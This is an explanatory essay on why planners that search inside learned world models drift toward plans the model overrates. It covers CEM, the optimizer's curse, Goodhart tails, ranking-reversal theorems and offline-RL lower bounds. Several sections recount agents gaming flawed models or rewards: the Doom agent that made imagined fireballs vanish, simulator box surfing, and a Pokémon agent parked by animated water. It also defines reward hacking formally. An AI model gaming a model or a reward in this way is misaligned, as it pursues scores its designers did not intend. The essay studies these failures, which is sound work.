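# Why a planner running inside its own world model cannot tell model errors from real opportunities

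## Planning inside a learned model of the world

A model-based planner chooses actions by predicting their consequences. A robot arm that has to move a cube, for example, can try thousands of movements in a simulation of the table and carry out only the one that scores best. Engineers write many such simulations by hand, but in much current work a neural network learns the simulation from recordings of the robot's actions and their results. A learned simulation contains errors, so some plans score well because they would work and others because the network predicts their results wrongly. The score does not distinguish these cases, so whoever decides whether to run a plan needs another way to tell them apart.

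### States, actions and rollouts

A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, such as the positions of the cube and the arm's joints, or a camera image. An *action* is what the agent does next, such as a motor command or a key press. A *world model* takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, treat this as the core meaning of the term but warn that research communities use it differently. Computer-vision researchers often mean a video generator, and people who build language agents may mean a text simulation of a website. Planning requires a model whose predictions depend on the action.

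*Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual way to train a world model. Researchers run the real system and record each state, the action taken and the state that followed. They then train a neural network to minimise the average squared difference between its predicted next state and the recorded one. This measures accuracy only one step ahead and only on states in the data, so training does not penalise errors about states that only a later plan would visit.

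In many recent world models, an encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and the model predicts the next latent state rather than the next image. The imagined future is then a sequence of latent states, which a person can't inspect as pictures without a separate decoder.

To look further than one step ahead, a program feeds the model's prediction back into it with the next action, and repeats. The result is an *imagined rollout*. Carrying out the same actions in the actual environment gives the *real rollout*. A plan's *predicted value* is its score in the imagined rollout, and its *true value* is its score in the real one. Robotics papers often use a cost instead, where lower is better. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026), for example, the predicted cost is the planner's objective applied to the future that the model predicts,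 and the true cost is the same objective applied to the frame that the simulator actually reaches.

A *planner* is a procedure that searches for the action sequence with the best predicted value. It can also search for a *policy*, a rule that picks an action in every state.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method (CEM), which Rubinstein published in the late 1990s, is a widely used planner. Suppose an agent stands in one of two rooms joined by a door, and the goal is a picture of it standing in the other room. With the settings that *LeWorldModel* (2026) and Tian and colleagues both use, the search runs as follows.

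1. Set up a bell-curve distribution for every number in the action sequence, with mean zero and spread one.
2. Draw 300 action sequences from these distributions.
3. Roll each sequence out in the world model and compute its predicted cost. In the version that *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) spells out, this is the squared distance between the last predicted latent state and the encoded goal picture.
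4. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost, the "elites".
5. Reset the means and spreads of the distributions to those of the elites.
6. Go back to step 2. After 30 rounds, return the final mean as the plan.

CEM samples candidates widely in the early rounds. As the elites become more alike, the spread shrinks and sampling concentrates around candidates the model rated well. CEM needs only a cost for each candidate, without gradients or knowledge of the model's internals. *LeWorldModel* notes that it becomes hard to apply when the action space is large.

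A search with 30 rounds of 300 candidates produces 9,000 imagined rollouts. In Tian and colleagues' set-up, each plan spans five model steps, so one search makes 45,000 predictions. The environment supplies the starting picture and the task supplies the goal picture, but the model produces every number that steers the search. The final plan is an average of the last round's elites, so it may not be one of the 9,000 candidates. By contrast, *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) runs 15 rounds with 10 elites and takes the first action of the best sequence it found.

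### Replanning

In *model predictive control* (MPC), as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the planner searches for a good sequence of actions under the model, executes only the first, observes the system's actual state, and searches again from there. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) shifts the rest of the old plan forward by one step and starts the next search from it. The loop can run fast. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) give the example of a drone whose trajectory planner runs about ten times a second.

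Replanning helps because each new observation replaces an imagined state with a real one, so errors in the imagined rollout have less time to accumulate. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task in which a two-link pendulum must swing upright. The paper says this is probably because the prediction horizon is short, and that replanning may also help.

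Replanning has a limit, because every new plan comes from the same model. If the model predicts that the agent can walk through part of a wall, an agent that has just bumped into that part may well get another plan that goes through it. A first action can also do damage that no later plan can repair. Replanning also hides the problem in benchmark results. Tian and colleagues point out that most benchmarks report whether an episode with replanning succeeded, not how often a single search ended in a bad plan.

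### The Doom agent that stopped the fireballs

The best-known example of a bad plan of this kind comes from *World Models*, in which Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent on a level of the video game Doom where monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and the level counts as solved if the average score is above 750.

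They first recorded 10,000 games played by an agent that acted at random. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. These two networks made up the world model. A controller with only 1,088 adjustable weights then learned to play entirely inside it. An evolutionary algorithm tried different settings of the weights and favoured those that survived longest in the imagined game. The procedure was therefore a planner in the sense above, and it searched over policies.

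In the first experiments, the search found an unintended policy. The agent moved in ways that stopped the imagined monsters from firing at all during some rollouts, and when a fireball did begin to form, the agent moved to make it vanish. Movement has no such effect in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber blame the model's approximate nature, which also showed in its failure to keep the number of monsters right. They add that, in their design, the controller received the recurrent network's internal memory as an input, which gave the search direct access to the internal states that the model used to generate the monsters.

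Their remedy was to make the imagined game more random. A setting called temperature controls how random each prediction is. They trained agents at five temperatures, then ran each agent in the actual game.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

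An agent that acted at random in the actual game averaged 210. The two agents with near-perfect predicted scores therefore did slightly worse than chance, and the best agent in the actual game had a mediocre predicted score. (The comparison is not a perfectly clean one, because each predicted score comes from a model with a different amount of randomness.)

The failure at temperature 0.10 has a different cause from the fireball trick. At that setting the imagined monsters never fire, whatever the agent does, because the network never switches into the mode in which it generates fireballs. Any behaviour would therefore have earned a high score. In both cases the predicted score was high because the model was wrong about fireballs.

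A planner that searches over action sequences can fail the same way. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) describes experiments with a toy in which a player swings a ball into a cup. A common failure was a plan that sent the ball into the cup through the bottom.

Researchers usually call this *model exploitation*, meaning that optimizing against a model leads to behaviour the model overrates. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), the phrase has no single origin and came into regular use only after Ha and Schmidhuber's paper and *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019). Before that, researchers spoke of "model bias", a term that Kurutach and colleagues trace to work from 1997, and *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) called much the same thing "planner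 overfitting".

### A wrong model is not a wrong goal

People often tell the Doom story alongside stories about badly chosen goals, and the two kinds of failure are easy to confuse. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, treats them in separate subsections. In one of its cases of a bad goal, an agent playing Pokémon earned reward for seeing new things on the screen. It stayed in the starting town, next to animated water and flowers, because the animation kept producing new images. The agent was acting directly in the game, not in a learned model of it, so the reward was real. The designers had defined the reward badly, and they fixed it by raising the threshold for what counted as new.

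A more accurate world model would have fixed the Doom agent's problem but not the Pokémon agent's. At most, it might have helped the Pokémon agent find the flowers sooner.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes the distinction precise with two parallel definitions. Model exploitation is possible if, for the same reward, policy A beats policy B under the learned model but B beats A under the true dynamics. Reward hacking, the standard name for the problem of the bad goal, is possible if, under the same dynamics, A beats B on the reward as written but B beats A on the reward the designer meant. The paper proves that a case of model exploitation can always be recast as a case of reward hacking by inventing a suitable reward. The reverse does not hold. Suppose that the reward depends only on which of two buttons an agent presses, and that A always presses one and B always presses the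 other. Errors about what happens next cannot change which policy ranks higher, but two reward functions that favour different buttons rank the policies in opposite orders.

Running the plan in the real world distinguishes a wrong model from a wrong goal. The model was wrong if the plan falls well short of its predicted value, measured the same way. If the plan achieves what the model predicted and people still dislike the result, the goal was wrong. A plan can have both problems.

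The comparison depends on which environment counts as real. Dharna and colleagues also describe an experiment in which agents played hide-and-seek inside a physics simulator, and the seekers learned to climb onto boxes and surf on them to the hiders' shelter. The designers had wanted strategies that did not exploit flaws in the physics engine, but box surfing does get the seekers around the shelter inside the simulator. If someone had wanted to use this behaviour on physical robots, the simulator would have been a hand-built world model, and box surfing would have been a plan that works only in the simulator.

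### What the planner would have to know

Suppose a search ends with a plan for which it has computed a high predicted value P. If T is the plan's true value and E is the model's error about that value, then P = T + E. The question is whether P is high because T is high or because E is high.

A plan is *genuine* if it achieves in the environment roughly what the model predicts, and *spurious* if its high predicted value comes from a model error, so that it fails when executed. Tian and colleagues call spurious plans "adversarial", by analogy with images that cause a classifier to make mistakes. The distinction is clear in their tasks because a plan that the model predicts will reach the goal either reaches it on execution or does not. When success is a matter of degree, the definition also needs a tolerance for how closely the result must match the prediction. When chance affects the outcome,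 one failure is weak evidence that a plan is spurious. For example, the best Doom agent averaged 1,092 steps with a standard deviation of 556, so a single short game would not have shown that its policy was spurious.

A planner also cannot tell a model error from a real opportunity by how strange a plan looks. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo broke the conventions of human play with its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol. Its co-developer David Silver recalls, in an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, that onlookers thought the operator might have made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game. A rule that rejected every odd-looking plan would also reject discoveries like this one, which are much of the reason for searching.

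Even if a model is accurate on average, it may be wrong about the plan that the planner chooses. The average error is the error to expect for a plan drawn at random from the test cases, but the planner chooses the plan with the highest score.

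## How search favours plans the model overrates

Suppose a world model's error E about any given plan averages zero. The plan with the highest predicted value will still have a positive error on average, because overrating a plan helps move it to the top of the ranking. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. On average, the recommended option will turn out worse than estimated, even if no single estimate is biased.

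Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let W be the plan with the highest predicted value and B the plan with the highest true value (they may be the same plan). Then

P(W) − T(W) ≥ P(W) − T(B) ≥ P(B) − T(B).

The left-hand inequality holds because no plan has a higher true value than B, and the right-hand one because no plan has a higher predicted value than W. The last term is the error about B, which averages zero because the scores do not affect which plan is B. The winner's error must therefore average zero or more, and it averages more than zero if errors sometimes push another plan's score above B's.

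### The size of the effect

Suppose several plans are equally good, and the model's errors in scoring them are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the plan with the largest error.

| Plans compared | Average error of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Smith and Winkler's figures, which Ben-Haim reproduces, stop at 10 plans, and the last two rows come from the same formula. A single plan has an error above 2 only about 2.3% of the time, but among 100 plans the chance that at least one does is 90%. The expected largest error grows slowly, though, rising by only about 0.7 from 100 plans to 1,000.

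The same calculation gives 3.8 for the 9,000 imagined rollouts of a CEM search, but CEM's candidates are not independent. Those in the late rounds are near copies of each other and share most of their errors, which weakens the effect. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the estimates are independent, at least one is too high 75% of the time, and the winner's error averages half the fixed amount. If the estimates are always too high or too low together, the winner's error averages zero. An error that raises every plan's score equally does not affect which plan wins. But CEM keeps sampling around its best scorers, so it can climb towards a large error that 9,000 random draws would probably miss.

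The effect also shrinks when some plans are clearly better than others. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values, but their program contained a mistake. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives the corrected results, some of which are several times larger than the originals.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Winner's average error, as first published | Corrected value | How often the best option wins |
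|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The old values still circulate, including in Ben-Haim's notes. With a gap of 1, the highest score belongs to the best option almost three times in four, but it is still about half a standard deviation too high.

The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes estimates too optimistic but doesn't make decisions bad. If the model is equally unreliable about all plans, the plan with the highest score is still the best bet. The inflated score does harm when someone uses it to decide whether to run the plan at all. A second model could rescore the plan without this bias, but only if its errors were independent of the first model's.

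### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate towards what one would have expected before seeing it, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The adjustment requires knowing how much true values vary between plans and how large the errors tend to be. If true values follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, and errors follow one with mean zero and standard deviation e, then a plan with predicted value P has an expected true value of

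m + (P − m) × s² / (s² + e²).

If s and e are both 1, the fraction is one half, so on average half of any score's excess over the mean is error. The highest-scoring of 1,000 such plans will score about 4.6 above the mean, and its true value will be about 2.3 above the mean, compared with about 3.2 for the best plan in the set. The search finds a good plan, though probably not the best one, and the plan's predicted gain is about twice its actual gain.

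The correction makes the winner's estimate right on average, but the true value of any particular plan remains quite uncertain. In the example, the true value still has a standard deviation of about 0.7 around the corrected estimate. A plan that scores 4 above the mean has an expected true value of 2, with a 95% range from 0.6 to 3.4. The correction shrinks every score by the same fraction, so the ranking stays the same. Neither the correction nor any other calculation that uses only the model can separate genuine plans from spurious ones.

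The ranking can change if the model is known to be less reliable about some plans than about others. If the mean is zero and s is 1, a plan that scores 3 with an error spread of 1 has an expected true value of 1.5. A plan that scores 4 with an error spread of 2 has an expected true value of only 0.8, so the plan with the lower score is the better choice.

Ben-Haim asks where these distributions are supposed to come from. Engineers can estimate the error spread from plans they have already executed, but a search may propose plans quite unlike those. If they believe e is 1 when it is really 2 for the plan at hand, they will correct a score of 4 to 2 instead of 0.8.

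### When a few errors are very large

Very large errors may be more common in a world model than on a bell curve, where errors of many standard deviations almost never occur. For example, a model that wrongly lets the agent walk through one part of a wall may be accurate for almost every plan but badly wrong for the few that go through that part.

To see what this does to a search, suppose that true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The model predicts the value of 999 plans in 1,000 exactly, and adds 10 to the value of the remaining one. On average, the winner then has these values:

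| Plans compared | Winner's predicted value | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 1.4 |

The average error over all plans is only 0.01. Searching 100 plans finds a better plan than searching 10, but searching 1,000 finds a worse one than searching 100, because there is now a 63% chance that at least one of the plans has the false bonus. In much larger searches, the chosen plan's true value would slowly rise again, because several plans would have the same bonus and the planner would choose the best of them.

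That recovery depends on the errors having an upper limit. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), an essay about optimizing for a flawed measurement, considers errors with no limit and distinguishes two kinds. Light-tailed errors become rare very fast as they get larger, while heavy-tailed errors become rare slowly. On a bell curve, a value more than 4 standard deviations above the mean has less than a 1% chance of being more than 5 above it. If the chance of exceeding x is instead proportional to 1/x³, a value above 4 has a 51% chance of being above 5.

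The essay's main result assumes that true values and errors are independent, that the errors are heavy-tailed, and that the true values have sufficiently lighter tails. Under these assumptions, as the minimum score for selecting a plan rises, the average true value of the selected plans eventually falls back to that of a plan picked at random, so the entire excess in their scores is error. If the errors are light-tailed instead, the average true value keeps rising with the minimum score, provided that true values have no upper limit. A companion post, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, contains the proofs.

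Whether errors have heavy tails has to be measured. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa measured the tails of reward models (networks that score an AI system's outputs during training) and found them consistent with light-tailed error. That is reassuring about those reward models, but a world model predicts what happens next and may make different kinds of errors.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. According to a comment below the essay, a measurement may track the true value well in ordinary situations and be unrelated to it elsewhere. The essay acknowledges that independence fails in real life. Picking plans by score is never worse on average than picking at random if independence holds, but it can be worse if independence fails, even when the scores are unbiased. Independence is likely to fail in a planner, because the search can move into states that are missing from the training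 data, where the errors may be larger.

### Reversed rankings

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* examines whether a wrong model must rank some policies wrongly, without treating the model's errors as random draws. It defines exploitation as a pair of policies that the model ranks in the wrong order.

Its main theorem concerns policies that choose actions at random, such as one that goes left 70% of the time in one room and 20% of the time in another. It applies to any set of policies that contains an *open set*, meaning that the set includes some policy and every other policy whose probabilities differ only slightly from it. On such a set, the learned model and the true dynamics must rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Apart from these two exceptions, the rankings cannot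 differ only about ties, with A ahead of B in one and level with B in the other.

The proof compares the directions in which the predicted value and the true value increase fastest. Suppose that one small step towards going left more often in room 1 adds 1 unit to the predicted value and 0.9 to the true value, while the same step in room 2 adds nothing to the predicted value and 0.1 to the true value. Combining one such step in room 1 with ten steps towards going left less often in room 2 raises the predicted value by 1 but changes the true value by 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1, so the old and new policies form a reversed pair. Such a change exists wherever the two directions differ. The paper also proves that if they coincide throughout the open set, the two rankings are the same everywhere.

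Restricting the search to policies that are nearly optimal, or that almost always choose the same action in a given state, does not help, because both sets of policies also contain open sets.

But the theorem does not imply that a planner will find a reversed pair, or that the reversal will be large. In the two-room example, a planner that follows the model's steepest improvement changes only its behaviour in room 1, and the true value rises by 0.9 for each step. This planner does not take the unusual combination of steps that leads to the reversed pair.

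The paper's title is also slightly stronger than its result, since a model can be imperfect and still rank all policies correctly. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, which excludes most robots. It also does not cover a finite list of candidate policies, and the paper gives a task with three policies that have the same ranking under any dynamics.

### The safe horizon

To exclude small reversals, the paper introduces a tolerance, ε. A reversal now counts only if the model ranks A above B by more than ε and the true dynamics rank B above A by more than ε. The paper then calculates how far ahead a planner can look before such a reversal becomes possible.

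The calculation assumes that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and that rewards count for less the later they come. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, each step's reward counts 90% as much as that of the step before. The sum of all these weights, 1/(1 − γ), is the *effective horizon*, which is 10 in this case. The model's error, δ, is the largest difference between the probability that the model gives to any outcome of a single step and the true probability, taken over all states and actions. No reversal larger than the tolerance is possible if the effective horizon is at most

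H = ½ × [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

At a tolerance of 1, the maximum reward for a single step, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of 0.01 allows an effective horizon of 11, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the safe horizon only about ninefold.

The paper uses a small example to show that no better formula can hold in general. An agent earns 1 per step until it falls into a pit, after which it earns nothing. In reality, button A is safe and button B drops the agent into the pit with probability δ, but the model swaps the two. With δ at 0.01 and an effective horizon of 11, always pressing the safe button is worth 11 and always pressing the risky one is worth 10. The model therefore values B at 1 more than A, when A is actually worth 1 more than B. At any longer horizon, the margin exceeds 1.

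Many reversals are smaller than the formula's upper bound. The paper also compares pairs of dynamics in a three-state world with an effective horizon of 10. In two of these pairs, the largest reversals had margins of 0.66 and 4.35, while the upper bounds were 8.79 and 8.52.

The formula is hard to use as a safety guarantee because δ is the model's worst error, not its average error. The earlier model, which is perfect except for a hole in a wall that doesn't really exist, predicts with certainty that the agent will pass through. In reality the agent never does, so δ is 1. With a tolerance of 1, the safe horizon is then only 2. Knowing δ would also require knowing the true outcome of every action in every state, including combinations no one has tried.

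### Average errors and decisions

Researchers usually judge a world model by its average prediction error, which is much easier to measure. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tests how well this average predicts planning success. In its small grid world, an agent has to fetch a key, open a door in a wall and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe each state. Six matter for the task, such as the agent's position and whether it is carrying the key. The other six describe distractions, such as a colour and objects that move at random.

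One experiment used 48 models, made by adding different amounts of noise to the true dynamics to control which numbers each model got wrong. The planner tried every sequence of four moves in the model and replanned after each real move. Two of the models had almost the same average squared error over ten-step rollouts, 0.151 and 0.152. The agent reached the goal in 97% of episodes with the first model, whose errors were all about distractions, but in 37% with the second, whose errors were mostly about things that mattered.

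Wang and colleagues then added seven models trained on data. Across all 55 models, the rank correlation between total error and success was only −0.25, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with more success. When they counted only errors in the six relevant numbers, the correlation was −0.84. Errors in these numbers also did more harm the further ahead the planner searched, in line with the safe-horizon formula.

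Which errors matter depends on the task. Wang and colleagues compared a model that was noisy about the colour with one that was noisy about another distraction. Both had led to 97% success in the original task, and the colour-noisy model had slightly lower total error. In a second task, the colour showed which of two squares was the goal, and the other square became a hazard. Success with the colour-noisy model fell to 82%, while success with the other model stayed at 97%. In 35 of 240 episodes, the agent walked into the hazard because the colour-noisy model had misidentified it as the goal. The model's low average error did not reveal that it would produce these spurious plans.

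A small average error can also hide a large error on a rare event. One network learned from 12,000 random moves, in which the agent seldom picked up the key. Its average error was small for each of the numbers that mattered. But when the agent picked up the key, the number for "carrying" should have been 1, and the network predicted 0.19, which was too low to open the door in the model. Every plan that went through the door therefore looked worthless, and the agent never reached the goal. Here the model underrated good plans, but a small average could just as easily hide a rare error that makes a bad plan look good.

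Counting only the relevant errors does not fully solve the problem. A network that learned to predict only the six relevant numbers had the lowest relevant error of the seven learned models, but an agent planning with it succeeded in 4% of episodes because the imagined rollouts drifted away from the training data. Wang and colleagues also tried to estimate from data which numbers matter, but their method put about 40% of the weight on distractions.

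These experiments measure how often planning succeeds, but not how far the model overrates the chosen plan. They also use a grid world, which is much simpler than a robot's camera images. The planner had an exact table of each state's true value, which a real planner would lack. The average errors come from rollouts in which a random policy, or a mixture of random and expert behaviour, chose the actions instead of the planner.

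## Why the model alone cannot say which plans are real

Suppose a delivery robot has recorded thousands of trips around an office building, and none of them went near a certain door. A network trained on these logs predicts that the door is open. The route through the door has a predicted value of 10 and a familiar detour has 6, so the planner proposes going through the door.

Two buildings could have produced these logs. In world A the door is open and the route earns 10, while in world B the door is locked and the route earns 0. Everything else is the same, so the robot would have recorded the same trips in either building. Training on those logs produces the same model, which predicts the same values. Nothing inside the robot therefore differs between world A, where the plan is genuine, and world B, where it is spurious.

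Now suppose that a program has to label the plan "genuine" or "spurious". It may read the logs and the model's weights, run any number of imagined rollouts and make random choices. Let q be the probability that it answers "genuine". Its inputs are the same in both worlds, so q is the same too. In world A the program is wrong with probability 1 − q, and in world B it is wrong with probability q. The two error rates add up to 1, however the program works. If it always answers "genuine", it is never wrong in world A and always wrong in world B. If it answers "genuine" 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time in world A and 90% of the time in world B. (Training usually involves some randomness, such as the network's initial weights, but this works the same way in both worlds, so q can average over it.)

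The robot can tell which world it is in by driving up to the real door and pushing it once, because the door opens in world A and stays shut in world B. Another thousand real trips along the detour would not change the error rates, because those trips would also look the same in both worlds.

### Logs that differ slightly

Logs from two different buildings would rarely be identical. Suppose the lock has a red light that is on only when the door is locked, and that in world B the camera has a 1 in 1,000 chance of recording the light on each trip. A program could then answer "spurious" if the light appears anywhere in the logs and "genuine" otherwise. It would be wrong only in world B, and only if the camera missed the light on every trip.

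| Logged trips | Chance that the light appears in world B's logs | Sum of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 3,000 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

No program can achieve a lower sum than this one. The reason is a general result that statisticians call Le Cam's two-point bound. It uses the *total variation distance* between the logs of the two worlds, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two worlds give to any event. In this example the event is that the light appears, so the distance is the number in the middle column. *Optimal Sparsity Testing in Linear regression Model* (2019) proves the bound in a general form, which for two fixed worlds reduces to

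error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ 1 − total variation distance.

To prove this, take all the possible logs that lead a program to answer "spurious", and let a and b be the probabilities of getting such logs in world A and world B. The program is wrong with probability a in world A and 1 − b in world B, and these add up to 1 − (b − a). By definition, b − a is at most the total variation distance, so the two error probabilities add up to at least 1 minus that distance.

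If the sum of the two error rates is large, at least one of them must be large. *Minimax optimal testing by classification* (2023) states that the error rate in the worse of the two worlds is at least half of 1 minus the distance. After 100 trips, any program therefore has an error rate of at least 45% in one of the worlds.

According to the lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023), every test must sometimes err unless the two worlds essentially never produce the same data. Pushing the door meets this condition if an unlocked door always opens. If an unlocked door sticks one time in ten, a single failed push doesn't settle whether the door is locked. If it sticks independently each time, three pushes reduce the sum of the error rates to 0.001.

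### More computation on the same logs

Searching ten times as long or rolling each plan out further into the future only works out more consequences of the same logs. This extra processing cannot push the error rates below Le Cam's bound, because the bound applies to every program that reads the logs, including one that processes them before labelling the plans. More search can even make spurious plans more common, since overrated plans tend to rise to the top of the ranking.

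Measuring the model's uncertainty has the same limit. Engineers can read out a model's confidence in its prediction about the door, or train several models on the same logs and compare them. If the models disagree about the door, this suggests that the logs do not cover it, but they disagree just as much in world A as in world B. The bound rules out a reliable choice between "genuine" and "spurious", but a program with a third possible answer, "untested", could give that answer correctly in both worlds.

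*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) makes a similar point about learning in general. A learner that can act in the world collects data with its own policy, which helps it test which models of the world are plausible, but a learner with a fixed dataset cannot collect new data this way.

### Evaluating policies from fixed data

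The door example depends on a single gap in the logs, but researchers have proved similar results for data with much less obvious gaps. These results come from offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything out. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as answering "what if" questions, because a policy has to depart from the recorded behaviour to improve on it.

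*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) studies how many recorded steps it takes to estimate the true value of a given policy. It assumes that d known numbers, called features, describe each state and action, and that the value of every policy is a weighted sum of these features. It also assumes that the recordings cover the features as evenly as possible. Under these generous assumptions, ordinary linear regression would give an accurate estimate from a moderate amount of data if the task lasted only one step. For a task with H steps, however, the paper proves that any method needs on the order of (d/2)^H recorded steps in the worst case. With ten features, that is about 10 million recorded steps for a ten-step task and about 95 trillion for a twenty-step task.

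The proof compares two worlds, much as in the door example. Each step of the task has several ordinary states, which appear in the recordings, and one special state, which does not. The policy stays in special states from start to finish and earns a total of 0 in one world and 1 in the other.

The recordings barely show this difference. In the last step, the ordinary states give a random reward of +1 or −1. With ten features and ten steps, the average reward is 0 in one world and 1/3125 in the other, so in the second world +1 comes up 50.016% of the time. The features link the special states to the ordinary ones so that this average grows by a factor of √5 with each step back towards the start, until it reaches 1. Any error in estimating it grows by the same factor. Until the recordings contain millions of these rewards, the total variation distance between the two worlds' datasets stays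 small, so no method can reliably tell which world produced the recordings.

A single real run of the policy would reveal the answer, because the rewards in the special states are deterministic and add up to exactly 0 or 1. The paper notes that with real rollouts, an existing method can find a nearly optimal policy using an amount of data that grows only polynomially.

The result covers any method that works from the recordings, including one that first trains a world model and then runs the policy inside it. But it is a worst-case result, so it shows that some environments are this hard without showing that a typical robot's environment is. Wang, Foster and Kakade give two conditions under which a moderate amount of data is enough. One is that the recordings come from situations close enough to those the policy would visit. The other is that the features satisfy a stronger condition that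 stops errors from growing at every step.

### How much coverage is enough

Even recordings of every reachable situation do not always solve the problem, as Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) prove in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*. In their construction, the recordings contain every state and action at least a sixteenth as often as any policy would visit them, and the learner knows that the value function of every policy is one of two candidates. Even so, the amount of data that any method needs grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, and there is no limit on how many states there can be.

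The difficulty comes from recordings of states that no policy can reach. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) gives the example of a cleaning robot that someone placed on a shelf for some of the recordings. The robot could never get there by itself, but a learner cannot tell this from the data, and the shelf recordings distort the learner's estimates.

*Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) proves that if data cover only the states where a good policy spends its time in the long run, even an arbitrarily large amount cannot guarantee a policy whose average reward is within ½ of the best possible. A policy learned from such data may have a small chance of leaving those states, and the data do not show how to get back. In the earlier example, the robot could record the detour forever without learning what to do on the other side of the door.

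The newest of these bounds comes from Liu and colleagues. Their learner is given four candidate value functions, one of which is correct, and recordings that cover the best policy well. But the recordings never contain two of the three last actions, one of which has a reward of −2, so the learner has to avoid both. It then needs a lot of data to work out which first action to take. A learner can therefore have the value function narrowed down almost exactly and still be unable to tell which policy is safe to use.

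How the data is collected also matters. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021) compares recordings from a policy fixed in advance with recordings from one that adapts to what it finds. With A actions in each state, S states and H steps, learning a policy within ε of the best takes on the order of A^min(S − 1, H)/ε² recorded runs in the worst case, even with the best choice of fixed policy. An adaptive policy needs only a polynomial number.

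Suppose a robot has to get through a corridor with ten forks. Each fork has four exits, only one of which leads onward, and a wrong turn ends the trip. A robot that picks exits at random gets through about once in a million trips, but one that remembers which exits it has tried needs at most 31 trips, since it can take no more than three wrong turns at each fork.

Offline methods have still done well on many benchmarks. In 2021, Xiao and colleagues found that these results almost always came from data collected by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. Such data already cover most of what a good policy would do. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) finds a similar dependence on coverage in imitation learning, where a program learns from recordings of an expert. The paper's lower bound for fixed data no longer applies if the expert visits every state often enough relative to how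 often the program's possible policies would visit it.

### A planner with accurate probabilities

A planner that uses probabilities may not need to know whether this particular door is open. If 70% of doors like this one are open, the route through the door is worth 7 on average, which is still more than the detour's 6. If the planner scores the route at 7 instead of 10 and takes it, it will earn 7 on average over many such doors, as predicted. Smith and Winkler's correction for the optimizer's curse relies on the same idea.

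This is a good way to make decisions, but it does not establish whether a particular plan is real. For any one door, the route earns either 10 or 0, and the planner's probability is 70% in both world A and world B. If it must label the route, its best choice is "genuine", which will be wrong for 30% of such doors. *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) derives Le Cam's inequality as a limit on this kind of average error. If the two worlds are equally likely, the average error is at least half of 1 minus the total variation distance between the distributions of logs they produce. When those distributions are identical, the distance is 0 and the minimum average error is 50%.

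Sometimes a planner can do well without the label. Liu and colleagues give an example with two possible worlds and three actions. The first action is worth 1 in the first world and 0 in the second, the second is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 0.99 in both. The third action is never the best, but it is worth only 0.01 less than the best, so the planner has little reason to find out which world is real. The label matters more in the door example, where taking the detour loses 4 if the door is open and taking the door loses 6 if it is locked. A robot that could try the door with little effort before committing to a route would do better than one that had to rely on the average.

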